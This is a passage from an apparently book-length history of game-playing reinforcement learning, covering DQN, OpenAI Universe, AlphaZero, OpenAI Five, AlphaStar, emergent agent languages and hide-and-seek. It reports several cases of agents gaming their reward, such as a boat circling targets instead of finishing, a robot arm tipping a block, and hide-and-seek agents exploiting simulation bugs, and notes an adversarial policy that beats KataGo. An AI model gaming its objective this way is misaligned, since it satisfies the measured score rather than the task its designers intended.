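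Information from human players did help. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) noted that no published method had learned anything on some Atari games, and reported results on the hardest ones from starting the agent at positions that human players had reached. In 2018 OpenAI used a similar method to score a then-record 74,500 points on Montezuma's Revenge from a single human demonstration. The agent practiced from selected points along the human's route, so it was never very far from a reward.

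### A general method, and Google's purchase

Most game-playing programs of the time relied heavily on their designers' knowledge of one game. DQN was given a picture, a score, a count of its remaining lives and a set of buttons, with no explanation of what the buttons did. The researchers chose its settings through informal trials on five games and then used the same settings on the other 44, so most of the results were a fair test of whether the method would work on games it was not designed for.

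DQN's success came partly from the design of its network. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Liang, Machado and colleagues looked for assumptions in DQN's structure that happened to suit Atari games. They built similar assumptions into a much simpler linear model, for example by giving it the relative positions of objects on the screen, and got scores competitive with DQN's. However, people had to design the linear model's features, whereas DQN learned its own.

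Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, about a month after the first Atari paper, for a reported $400 million or more. DeepMind sold no important product, and its Atari player was the best public evidence that its plan for general AI might work. The player probably helped the sale, although the talks must have started before the paper came out. A year later, in *From Pixels to Actions*, a post on Google's research blog, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) called DQN the first demonstration of a "general purpose learning agent" of its kind. They hoped the technology would lead to products that could handle requests such as "Okay Google, plan me a great backpacking trip through Europe!" DQN had no language ability or knowledge of Europe, which such a request requires.

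DeepMind's method was general, but it produced 49 separate agents, each of which could play only one game. The network that had mastered Breakout could not play Pong, although both games consist of hitting a ball with a paddle.

DQN counts as more general under Legg and Hutter's definition, which treats an agent's way of learning as part of the agent. The agent is then the untrained program, which did well in many environments. I think that is a fair defense of the word "general", but a weak one when the subject is general AI. DQN needed another 38 days of play for every new game and learned its forty-ninth no faster than its first. People who have played many video games usually learn a new one faster.

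### Gym and Universe

OpenAI set out to supply the variety of tasks that a general agent would need. Its first tool was Gym, which bit-tech's *OpenAI launches Universe training platform* (2016) dates to April 2016. Gym gave researchers a collection of tasks, from balancing a pole to playing Atari games, with a common interface, so they could try one learning program on many tasks without rewriting it.

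Universe, which followed in December 2016, was far more ambitious. It was meant to let an agent use almost any software that a person can. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told MIT Technology Review (*New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer*, 2016) that Universe's most important product would be algorithms that learn from experience in many domains and apply it to a new problem. An agent that did well on Universe by using what it already knew would, he said, be "significantly more intelligent than anything that exists today". In *Issue 19* of his newsletter Import AI, OpenAI's Jack Clark (2016) suggested that environments and computing power were becoming more important than fixed data sets in the competition between laboratories.

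Other laboratories had similar plans. Microsoft had released Malmo, a version of the building game Minecraft for AI programs, in July 2016. Two days before Universe came out, DeepMind released DeepMind Lab, the three-dimensional world it used for its own agents. *Open-sourcing DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016) described a research program of building both more intelligent agents and more complex environments for them.

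According to its documentation, OpenAI's *Universe* ran each game or website inside a container, an isolated package of software that can run on any machine. The agent connected to it through a remote desktop program, receiving the pixels on the screen and sending back key presses and mouse movements, so OpenAI did not need access to the program's code. In the example for beginners, a scripted agent plays a racing game called Dusk Drive by holding down the up arrow.

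The first release of OpenAI's Universe had more than 1,000 environments, including Atari games, browser games and World of Bits, a set of web tasks such as filling in forms. Only a few hundred of them came with a reward. In the rest, an agent could look at the screen and press keys, but it had no score to learn from.

OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, who worked on Universe, recalls that it was already winding down when the company began its Dota 2 project (Brockman, in *How I became a machine learning practitioner*). That project was well under way by July 2017. OpenAI later deprecated Universe and directed users to a replacement, Gym Retro.

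At OpenAI, Andrej Karpathy worked on an agent meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He now regards the whole emphasis on games as a misstep, and in a 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he blamed sparse reward for what went wrong. An agent that starts by pressing keys and clicking at random will hardly ever complete a task on a web page, so it rarely gets the reward it would learn from. Booking a flight presents the same problem as Montezuma's Revenge but with many more possible actions, since the mouse can click on thousands of different points and the agent also has to type the right city.

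OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) described engineering problems with Universe. Universe ran only in real time, and the program on the screen kept going while the agent chose its next action. It was also unreliable, because it often had to infer the state of a game from the screen image. An Atari emulator can run much faster than the original console, but 38 days of experience in Universe took 38 days unless researchers paid to run many copies at once.

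Both explanations are probably right, for different parts of Universe. Faster and more reliable software would have helped with arcade games, where points come often, but it would have done little for long tasks on the web, where an agent would not have stumbled on the reward even with a thousand times more attempts.

Designers can address sparse reward by rewarding progress along the way, but an agent may then earn reward without completing the task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early Universe experiment in which an agent in a boat-racing game got points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to hit the same targets repeatedly, which scored more than finishing the race. In another laboratory's experiment, a simulated robot arm had to lift a red block and stack it on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom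 face. It learned to tip the block over, which raised that face without lifting the block.

Emma Brunskill, a reinforcement learning specialist then at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that learning by trial and error requires many errors, which are unacceptable in many real tasks. This limit would have applied even if Universe had worked. A program that learned to teach arithmetic by trial and error would fail its first pupils. "I don't want to have a million students not learn fractions," she told MIT Technology Review.

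### How much practice, and how well it transferred

By 2018 some reinforcement learning researchers were openly frustrated with the method. Alex Irpan, who was using it for robotics at Google, collected its problems in a widely read essay, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018). The best Atari agent then available was Rainbow, which combined several improvements to DQN. Irpan calculated that Rainbow needed 18 million frames, or about 83 hours of play, before its median score across 57 games matched a human's. The previous record was 70 million frames, and the original DQN did not reach that level in 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play. (DeepMind's count of 29 games at human level had used a lower threshold, 75 percent of the human score.) Irpan noted that most people pick up an Atari game within a few minutes.

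The comparison is somewhat unfair to DQN, which started without the knowledge that people bring to a game. As Kumaran and Hassabis had observed, people who play Breakout already know how to bounce a ball off a wall. They can also recognize a ladder, a key or a skull, and guess what each is for. But an agent that has to learn such things from scratch in every game will need an enormous amount of practice.

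Results were also erratic. Irpan trained an agent ten times on the very simple task of balancing a pendulum, changing only the random numbers it started from. Three of the ten runs failed, which counted as success by the standards of the field. Older methods often did better where a simulator was available. A standard search program easily outscored DQN on Atari games, though it could try out moves in the emulator before choosing one and DQN could not.

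Irpan also complained that agents learned one environment and little else. He contrasted this with image recognition, where engineers routinely took a network trained on ImageNet and adapted it to a new task. José Hernández-Orallo, who designs tests of machine intelligence, said in Scientific American's *Tech Giants Open Virtual Worlds to Bevy of AI Programs* that a network could learn its way through a three-dimensional maze fairly quickly, but "if you change the colour of the maze, the system is completely lost".

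Two OpenAI projects measured the problem. The first was a 2018 contest based on the Sonic the Hedgehog games, in which the player runs and jumps through a level from left to right. Contestants could train their agents as long as they liked on a set of existing levels. OpenAI then tested the agents on new levels, giving them about 18 hours of play on each to adapt. Adapting to a new level was much easier than moving to a different game, since the character, the controls and the physics stayed the same.

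In OpenAI's own trials before the contest, practice on the training levels nearly doubled the score of PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, on new levels. Without that practice, PPO did worse than the strongest alternatives OpenAI had tried. But people who had played the training levels for two hours and each new level for one hour did far better than any of the programs.

The contest narrowed this gap only a little. Of the 923 teams that registered, 229 submitted a solution. OpenAI ran the ten best on 11 levels that professional designers had made for the final, with a theoretical maximum score of 10,000. The winner scored 4,692, against 4,070 for OpenAI's best baseline. Training on dozens of similar levels beforehand gave little advantage. The second-placed team scored 4,446 with a well-tuned agent that learned every level from scratch, and its results got worse when it tried training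 on the other levels first.

The second project used CoinRun, a simple platform game whose levels can be generated by computer in unlimited numbers. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained nine agents for 256 million steps each, using different numbers of levels, and then tested them on levels they had never seen. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and there was a noticeable gap even with 16,000. One agent had an unlimited supply of levels and went through about two million.

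CoinRun gives some support to the idea behind Universe, because the gap between performance on training levels and on new levels shrank as the variety of training levels grew. It also shows how much variety a network needed to learn one small game properly. Universe had only a thousand environments, which differed in almost everything, and no one knew how to generate millions of different websites and games with a reliable reward in each.

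### From Agent57 to agents built on language models

DeepMind continued to work on Atari. Its *Agent57* (2020) was the first program to beat the human baseline on all 57 games of the enlarged benchmark, according to the leaderboard site CodeSOTA's *atari-2600*. These included Montezuma's Revenge and the other games with sparse reward. The full training run took 90 billion frames per game, or about 47 years of continuous play.

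*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) shows how far the amount of play could be reduced. On the game Alien, Agent57 scored 3,094 after a billion frames, or about six months of play, and 252,890 after 90 billion. A newer agent, MEME, reached 41,049 in 200 million frames. On Asterix, MEME scored higher after 200 million frames than Agent57 did after 90 billion. So sample efficiency improved a great deal, and reinforcement learning proved able to overcome sparse reward, at least in games. But each game still needed a separate network, and 200 million frames is more than a month of play.

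In 2022 OpenAI returned to the idea behind Universe with a different method. It trained a network on a huge collection of videos of people playing Minecraft, then refined it until it could make diamond tools, which takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes. Because the network learned from watching people first, it did not have to find its first reward by accident. It used ordinary key presses and mouse movements, and OpenAI described it as a step towards agents that can use computers in general.

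In 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites, fill in forms and make spreadsheets on a virtual computer. Its developers code-named the part that operates the screen "World of Bits 2". *World of Bits*, a 2017 paper, concluded that "the gap between agents and humans remains large" (quoted in The Decoder, *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*). The new agent also learned by trial and error. OpenAI gave it tools and difficult tasks, ran hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once, and rewarded it for completing the tasks correctly and efficiently.

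The main difference was the starting point, a large pre-trained model that could already read a web page and follow an instruction. Casey Chu, one of the developers, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that a model has to be able to complete basic tasks before reinforcement learning can begin, and that his team had spent two or three years getting it to that point. Such a model succeeds often enough to learn, so the reward is no longer sparse, even though the task and the reward may be the same as in 2017. His colleague Isa Fulford added that reinforcement learning then needed only a tiny amount of data compared with pre-training.

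Chu attributed the change to scale, and guessed that the project had used about 100,000 times as much computation as the original. That figure covers both pre-training and reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from it how well an agent without pre-training would have done with the same computation. The Atari results suggest that that much computation would have helped a lot in games with a clear score. It seems much less likely to have helped with booking flights, because an agent that started by acting at random would also have had to discover written language.

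Developers also returned to games with language models. In May 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a role-playing game that takes most people dozens of hours, using software that an outside programmer wrote to give it maps and other information. That November DeepMind presented SIMA 2, an agent built on Gemini that follows instructions in three-dimensional games, including some it was not trained on.

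The environments have changed too. By mid-2026 Microsoft had built *Echoverse*, a set of only twelve training worlds for agents that use computers. Ten each imitate one kind of software in depth, and the other two each drill a single skill. One of those skills is choosing a date from a pop-up calendar, which Fulford had named as the hardest task for OpenAI's agent. Microsoft found that reinforcement learning in these worlds improved an agent's performance on tasks it had not trained on and taught it to finish in fewer steps.

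## Self-play and worlds of many agents

People had to find or build every game, maze and web form that these agents practiced on. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind called this bottleneck the "problem problem" in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019). They thought the solution was to let agents set problems for each other.

Self-play is the simplest way to give an agent an opponent that improves as it does, because the agent trains against itself. DeepMind and OpenAI used the method to beat some of the world's best players at Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2. Other researchers hoped that populations of agents would develop tools, cooperation and even language under similar competitive pressure.

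### An opponent of equal skill

Leibo and Hughes's group imagined a version of Go for one player, who places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board with stones. Once a learner finds this solution, it has nothing left to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

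The opponent also has to be about as good as the learner. A beginner loses to a world champion whatever moves it tries, so it learns almost nothing about which moves were better. By a rough measure from information theory, the result of an evenly matched game provides 1 bit of information, but if the learner wins only one game in a thousand, the average result provides about 0.011 bits. This is the problem of sparse reward again, and self-play solves it for games with two sides because a learner playing a copy of itself has even odds at every level of skill. The rules determine the winner, so nobody has to label anything or supply examples of good play.

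Self-play doesn't guarantee improvement. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock will lose to a new version that always plays paper, which will lose to one that always plays scissors, which will lose to rock. Each version beats the one before, but the agent gets no better. Something similar can happen in complicated games if an agent forgets how to beat strategies that its recent opponents have stopped using. Designers therefore usually make the agent play some of its games against a varied collection of older versions of itself.

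### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Go was a natural target because the methods that worked for chess had failed there. A player has around 250 possible moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody had written good rules for judging a position. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from a database of their games, then improved through self-play. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one.

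In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. It started with random moves, and after three days of training it beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. It still relied on some features of Go. For example, rotating or reflecting a Go board gives an equivalent position, so the program could make eight training positions out of one. That doesn't work in chess, where pawns move in only one direction.

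AlphaZero removed these remaining aids. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used one program for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces return to the board on the other side. They gave it the rules of each game and nearly identical settings. It learned by repeating this cycle:

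1. A neural network looks at a position and returns a probability p for each legal move and a number v, its estimate of the final result. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.
2. A search program explores what might follow. It plays out 800 short lines from the position, favoring moves with a high probability, moves that have led to good positions, and moves it has not tried much. The share of the lines that went through each move gives a new set of probabilities, π.
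3. The program picks a move according to π, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends with a result z.
4. Training adjusts the network so that v moves closer to z and p moves closer to π. The improved network then plays the next games.

The quantity that training reduces is:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a) + c × ‖θ‖²

The sum runs over all legal moves a. The last term is a small penalty on large network weights θ, and c sets the size of the penalty.

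Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and estimates the result at 0.1. The search sends 200 of its 800 lines through the first move, 560 through the second and 40 through the third, so π is 0.25, 0.7 and 0.05. The player wins. The error in the estimate is then (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and the second term is about 1.10. If the network's probabilities had matched π, the second term would have been about 0.75, its minimum for this π. Training therefore raises the probability of the second move and the estimate for the position.

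The cycle works because looking ahead usually produces better moves than the network's first suggestion. The network learns to immediately suggest moves that the search took 800 lines to find, and the next search starts from these better suggestions. Game results correct the search's errors, since a move that looks good in the search but loses games will end up with a low estimate.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the champion chess program, after four hours of training. Training was this fast because Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialized processors to generate games and another 64 to train the network. The full run for chess took about 44 million games. The finished program won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the other 72. It also beat the champion shogi program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws, and a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days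 by 60 to 40.

Chess programmers objected that Stockfish had too little memory and an unnatural fixed minute per move. DeepMind later ran a 1,000-game match under conditions closer to a tournament, and AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined far fewer positions, about 80,000 a second against Stockfish's 70 million, because its network picked out the promising ones. During training it discovered the twelve most popular human openings on its own, though it later stopped using some of them. Human professionals have since imitated its sacrifices of pieces for a better position.

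*Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong. AlphaZero answers Legg and Hutter's complaint about Deep Blue, since its engineers could handle a change in the rules of chess by entering the new rules and retraining it. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, as it had with DQN, so the chess network had no training in shogi.

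The search also needed exact rules to compute the position each move would lead to. DeepMind's MuZero, from late 2019, learned to predict the consequences of moves instead, and played Atari games as well. But it still needed a game that it could play millions of times.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI chose Dota 2, a much messier game. Two teams of five players each defend a base and try to destroy the enemy's. Each player controls one hero, who collects gold, buys equipment and fights, while computer-controlled soldiers called creeps keep marching from each base towards the other. Much of the map is hidden at any moment. A typical match lasts about 45 minutes.

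Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said in Weights & Biases' *What could make AI conscious?* that they chose Dota because they wanted a game so complicated that progress "would be undeniable". He noted that simulated humanoids had been learning to walk for years without any of it working in reality, whereas Dota had players who devoted their lives to the game and would do their best to win. Zaremba thought that Elon Musk, another co-founder, had suggested it.

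Greg Brockman gave a more practical account in Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017). The team went down the list of the most popular games on Twitch, a site where people watch others play. League of Legends came first, but it didn't run on the Linux operating system and had no interface for outside programs. Dota 2 was the first game on the list with everything they needed.

OpenAI started with the one-against-one version of Dota 2. Rafal Jozefowicz, who had watched more than 1,000 hours of Dota, spent three months writing a bot by hand. Colleagues then tried reinforcement learning with self-play, and after a week or two of engineering, the learned bot beat the handwritten one. In August 2017 it beat professionals at The International, the game's annual championship. Other players soon found ways to beat it, for instance by luring crowds of creeps into chasing them around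 the map, a tactic that had not come up in self-play.

Brockman also trained a network to copy human players from recordings of their games. Good players slow their own creeps at the start by walking in front of them in a zigzag. The network learned the zigzag but sometimes did it with no creeps nearby. A colleague then continued its training with reinforcement learning, which corrected this mistake and made the network extremely good at using the zigzag to slow creeps.

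#### How it trained

The full five-against-five system, OpenAI Five, learned without training on human games. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a network of about 159 million weights, most of them in an LSTM, the recurrent design that Graves had used to generate text. Five copies of the network each controlled one hero and chose an action 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times in a match, compared with the usual 80 or so moves in a game of chess. At each step, a copy received around 16,000 numbers describing the visible part of the game and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions.

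The latest version played against itself in 80 percent of its training games and against older versions in the rest, which was meant to keep it from cycling through the same strategies. The program kept a score for each older version and lowered it whenever the latest version won, so it gradually stopped choosing opponents that were too easy.

Even with equal opponents, a single win or loss after 20,000 decisions in Dota 2 gave little information about which decisions mattered. OpenAI's staff therefore used their knowledge of the game to add rewards for events such as collecting resources and a penalty for a hero's death. They subtracted the other team's rewards, which kept the contest balanced. Early in training, each hero earned more for its own successes, and later the five heroes on a team increasingly shared their rewards.

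Some useful actions were still too hard to find by accident. Roshan, a powerful monster, stays in one place on the map and drops valuable rewards when a team kills it. Early agents always lost to it, so they learned to stay away and kept doing so even after they were strong enough to win. OpenAI randomized Roshan's health in each training game, so the agents sometimes met a very weak Roshan and discovered that killing it brought rewards.

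The final run lasted from June 2018 to April 2019 and included 180 days of training. By OpenAI's count, the system played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota. It needed fresh experience almost constantly. In tests early in training, using each piece of experience two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from becoming competent.

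Both Dota and OpenAI's network for playing it changed repeatedly during the project. The team therefore developed methods, which it called surgery, for adding inputs or enlarging layers without destroying what the agent had learned, and used them more than twenty times. After the project, the team trained a new agent from scratch on the final version with about a fifth as much computation, and it beat the old agent in over 98 percent of games.

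Zaremba said the project had involved more Dota-specific work than was ideal. He thought its most surprising result was that existing methods worked extremely well with enough scale. At the beginning, people had said that current reinforcement learning had no chance, and they had considered several alternatives.

#### The matches

These are OpenAI Five's results against the strongest opponents, as Berner and colleagues list them:

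| Date | Opponent | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 5, 2018 | A team of commentators and former professionals | 2 | 1 |
| August 9, 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 |
| August 22–23, 2018 | Two professional teams at The International | 0 | 2 |
| October 5, 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 |
| January 16, 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 |
| February 1, 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 |
| April 13, 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2 | 0 |

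The earlier versions were weak in long matches. They tended to gather all five heroes for big fights at the start, and often won within 20 minutes. If the other team avoided those fights and built up its strength, the program fell behind and could not recover. All five losses in the table lasted more than 35 minutes, and both losses at The International lasted more than 45. In the game it lost to the commentators, the audience had picked its heroes. By October the program could also win long matches, including two of more than 48 minutes against Team Lithium.

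OG lost to OpenAI Five at a restricted form of Dota. Only 17 of the 117 heroes were available, which allowed 6,188 teams of five instead of about 168 million. OpenAI also removed items that let a player control several units at once, and the program followed handwritten rules to buy equipment. It received exact data instead of reading a screen, so it could check everything visible at once, while a person had to click around. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, only slightly faster than the usual human time of about 250.

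Berner and colleagues partly answered the complaint about the limited pool of heroes. They found that training with 80 heroes slowed early progress by only about 20 percent, so the limit may have had more to do with time and money than with the method. But they tested only the early stages of training, and nobody trained a champion-level system on the full game.

After the match with OG, OpenAI let the public play against the program for four days. Berner and colleagues report 7,257 competitive games, of which the program won 7,215, or 99.4 percent. Another published total, 42,729, probably includes games in which people and the program were teammates. The often repeated figure of 99.4 percent includes 3,140 abandoned games that OpenAI counted as wins, some of which people left before the main game had begun. The program won 4,075 of the 4,117 games that people finished, or 99.0 percent.

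Only 29 of 3,193 teams beat the system, so for most people it was practically unbeatable. Those 29 teams won 42 games in total, so at least one team won more than once. This suggests that somebody had found a repeatable method, although a very strong team might also win twice by ordinary play.

### AlphaStar

DeepMind worked on StarCraft II at about the same time. In this game, each player builds a base, gathers resources and commands an army that may contain over a hundred units. Strategies counter each other in a cycle. An early attack beats a player who has invested in the economy, strong early defenses beat the attack, and investing in the economy beats a player who spent too much on defense. An agent trained by plain self-play could easily cycle through these strategies without improving.

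DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate people by predicting the actions of human players in nearly a million recorded games. The resulting network alone ranked above about 84 percent of players on the game's official ladder. DeepMind then trained a league of many agents. The main agents had to beat all the others, including past versions. Exploiter agents trained only to find flaws in the main agents or in the league as a whole, which the main agents then had to overcome. Berner and colleagues point to another difference from OpenAI Five: AlphaStar used statistics from human games to guide choices such as the order of its buildings, while OpenAI had written rules for comparable decisions.

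In January 2019 DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two StarCraft II professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, by five games to none each. Its agents had trained for the equivalent of up to 200 years of play. They played only one of the three factions, Protoss, on a single map, and could see all their visible areas at once without moving a camera. They also gave bursts of commands faster and more precisely than any person could. In a live game the same month, Komincz beat a newer version that had to move its camera. He repeatedly attacked its base with a small force carried by a flying transport. AlphaStar failed to defend effectively, and kept turning its main army back to deal with the raid before sending it out again.

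The final version, which DeepMind published in October 2019, played all three factions under fairly realistic limits on its speed and camera. It reached Grandmaster, the ladder's top rank, with ratings above 99.8 percent of active players, though the best professionals were still stronger.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, weakens the claim that self-play makes human data unnecessary. Its agents played much worse when DeepMind trained them without recordings of human games. The game allowed so many actions that self-play from random behavior explored only a small part of it, and the recordings gave the agents sensible strategies to improve on. Even before self-play, training to predict people's actions had made the program better than most human players.

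### Languages that agents invented

Cooperation between agents might produce language, as competition had produced expert strategy. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) argued that models trained on human text capture how words go together but not what language is for. In their view, an agent understands language when it can use it to get something done. This practical version of the grounding argument suggested that agents should develop language because they needed it.

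Their agents moved around a flat surface with a few colored landmarks. Each agent had a private goal, which often involved another agent: the green agent might need the blue agent to go to the red landmark. All the agents shared one reward, so each benefited from helping the others. At each step an agent could move, turn its gaze and send one of up to 20 symbols that had no meaning at the start. Each agent saw the world from its own angle, so directions such as "top left" had no shared meaning.

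The agents developed separate symbols for colors, actions and other agents. In one exchange, an agent sent three symbols that the researchers translated as "go to", "red" and "blue agent". The symbol for "go to" tended to come first when only two agents were present, because the listener could set off for the middle of the landmarks before hearing which one to visit. When the world contained a single landmark, the agents developed no word for it. If the researchers took the symbols away, agents pointed with their gaze, or led or pushed each other to the target.

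The researchers had to encourage this orderly vocabulary, because agents left without help can settle on codes that work but have nothing like words and grammar. They rewarded agents for using symbols that were already popular, which discouraged synonyms and a separate word for every situation. They also rewarded them for guessing the other agents' goals. Finally, they computed exactly how small changes in each agent's behavior would change the total reward, which is possible only in a simulated world whose mathematics is known.

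*Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016), by Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, used a simpler game with photographs. A sender saw two pictures, knew which was the target, and sent one symbol. The receiver saw the same pictures and had to choose the target. Pairs of agents learned to do this very well, but it was often unclear what their symbols stood for. The researchers brought the symbols closer to English by also training the sender to name pictures with human labels.

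*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017) made the main objection. In its experiments, one agent questioned another about an object's color, shape and style. The pairs did the task nearly perfectly, but when they had plenty of symbols, they invented something like a code book, with little structure that could extend to new objects. Their language became more like a human one only when the researchers reduced the vocabulary and took away one agent's memory.

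Human conventions were also hard to preserve. In 2017 Facebook researchers trained programs to bargain over books, hats and balls, first by imitating human conversations and then by negotiating with each other for reward. The reward did not depend on whether people could understand the programs, and when both programs kept learning, their language drifted away from English. The researchers therefore held one of them fixed while the other learned.

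The rules of chess are enough to determine which moves are good, so a machine can rediscover and improve on human openings by itself. But nothing in a world of colored landmarks determines that the word "red" should mean red, let alone that English has irregular verbs, so agents that invented a rich language would still have to learn a human one. Mordatch and Abbeel recognized this and wanted to add exposure to human language later.

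*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) gives research on communication between agents two purposes, to study how human language may have evolved and to make networks more flexible by letting them solve problems together. The experiments suit the first purpose well, since researchers can change one condition and see what happens to the language. They were a weaker route to machines that could talk with people, since they had produced vocabularies of a few dozen symbols at a time when language models were writing whole paragraphs.

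### Selfish agents in shared worlds

Many real situations mix competition with cooperation. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied such situations with DQN, which DeepMind had developed for Atari games. Each agent had its own network and treated the other agents as part of the environment.

Economists usually study such conflicts with games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score lower when they both defect than when they both cooperate. In the usual version, a player cooperates or defects by making one choice, whereas DeepMind's agents had to learn the behavior step by step.

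In a game called Gathering, two agents collected apples that grew back after a while. Each could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a time. Firing earned no direct reward. After 40 million steps of training, agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful but fired often when they were scarce. In Wolfpack, two agents hunted a third, and both got a reward if they were near the prey when it was caught. Agents cooperated more when the bonus for hunting together was larger.

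Larger networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. The researchers attributed this to the larger networks' ability to learn the harder behavior in each game. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and coordinating a hunt takes more skill than chasing prey alone. A standard payoff table would not show this effect because it leaves out how hard a decision is to carry out.

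The finding is useful for studying incentives, and it counts against the idea that more capable agents will automatically become more cooperative. It was weaker evidence for the larger hope of Leibo and Hughes's manifesto two years later. They argued that the truly intelligent units are human communities, which compose symphonies and send people to the moon, and that copying individual abilities such as memory and planning would probably not be enough. They conceded that agents may repeat the same cycles forever, and that animals also compete without building civilizations. They explained the difference by people's long cultural memory, which lets innovations accumulate. The small worlds of 2017 had no such memory. Language models would later learn from a large part of humanity's written record, a fairly literal form of cultural memory, although the manifesto did not propose that route.

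### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), a paper from OpenAI, describes a game between one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab an object or lock it in place. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40 percent of each round. After that, the hiders earned 1 point at each step if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 point otherwise, while the seekers got the opposite. Neither side earned points for using the objects.

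| Stage | What the agents had learned | Rounds played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | The beginning |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls of the shelters | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the area | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter | About 380 million |
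| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

Each discovery created a new problem for the other side, as the theory predicted. Hiders also learned to divide the work, with each fetching a different box. OpenAI's staff had expected the fourth stage to be the last, and the box riding surprised them. Agents could ride boxes because they could push themselves along even when off the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them.

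The agents exploited other flaws in the simulation just as ingeniously. Some hiders, for instance, left the play area while shielding themselves with boxes. Like the boat that circled its targets instead of finishing the race, the agents learned whatever earned reward in the program. A strategy that depended on a fault in the simulated physics would not work in a real room.

The sequence also depended on the designers' choices. Fewer stages appeared when the researchers made the worlds less varied, and agents trained on small batches of experience never reached the fourth. Baker and colleagues thought the game as it stood probably had no seventh stage. They presented it as a proof of concept and hoped richer worlds would allow unlimited growth.

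To find out whether the agents had learned anything more general, the researchers gave them five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and the same controls. They compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents that had previously earned rewards for exploring unfamiliar situations:

- Remembering how many boxes had disappeared behind each side of a wall. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than the explorers.
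- Locking a box and returning to the starting point. They did slightly better than both other groups.
- Finding out the right order in which to lock four boxes. They did slightly better.
- Putting boxes on marked places. They did slightly better.
- Building a shelter around a cylinder. They reached the same final score as agents that started from scratch, but learned more slowly.

The shelter result is especially disappointing because hiders had spent hundreds of millions of rounds building shelters. The researchers suspected that such skills were too entangled with the rest of the agents' behavior for further training to reuse easily, whereas general features, such as a sense of where things are, carried over better. The test suggests that the hiders had learned to win at hide-and-seek without learning to build shelters for other purposes, although the videos make it look as if they had.

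### From superhuman play to general ability

Beating the world's best strategists is much weaker evidence of general intelligence in a program with 45,000 years of practice at one game than it is in a person. A spectator may reasonably infer that the machine has something like its opponents' general intelligence, because a person who learns a complicated game quickly will probably learn other things quickly too.

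Even within its own game, a superhuman program can have surprising gaps. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program in the AlphaZero tradition that is much stronger than any person. Their program played badly by ordinary standards, but it won most of its games by luring KataGo into a type of encirclement that KataGo misjudged. A strong amateur learned the method and also beat KataGo. Self-play had produced few such positions because both sides had the same weakness.

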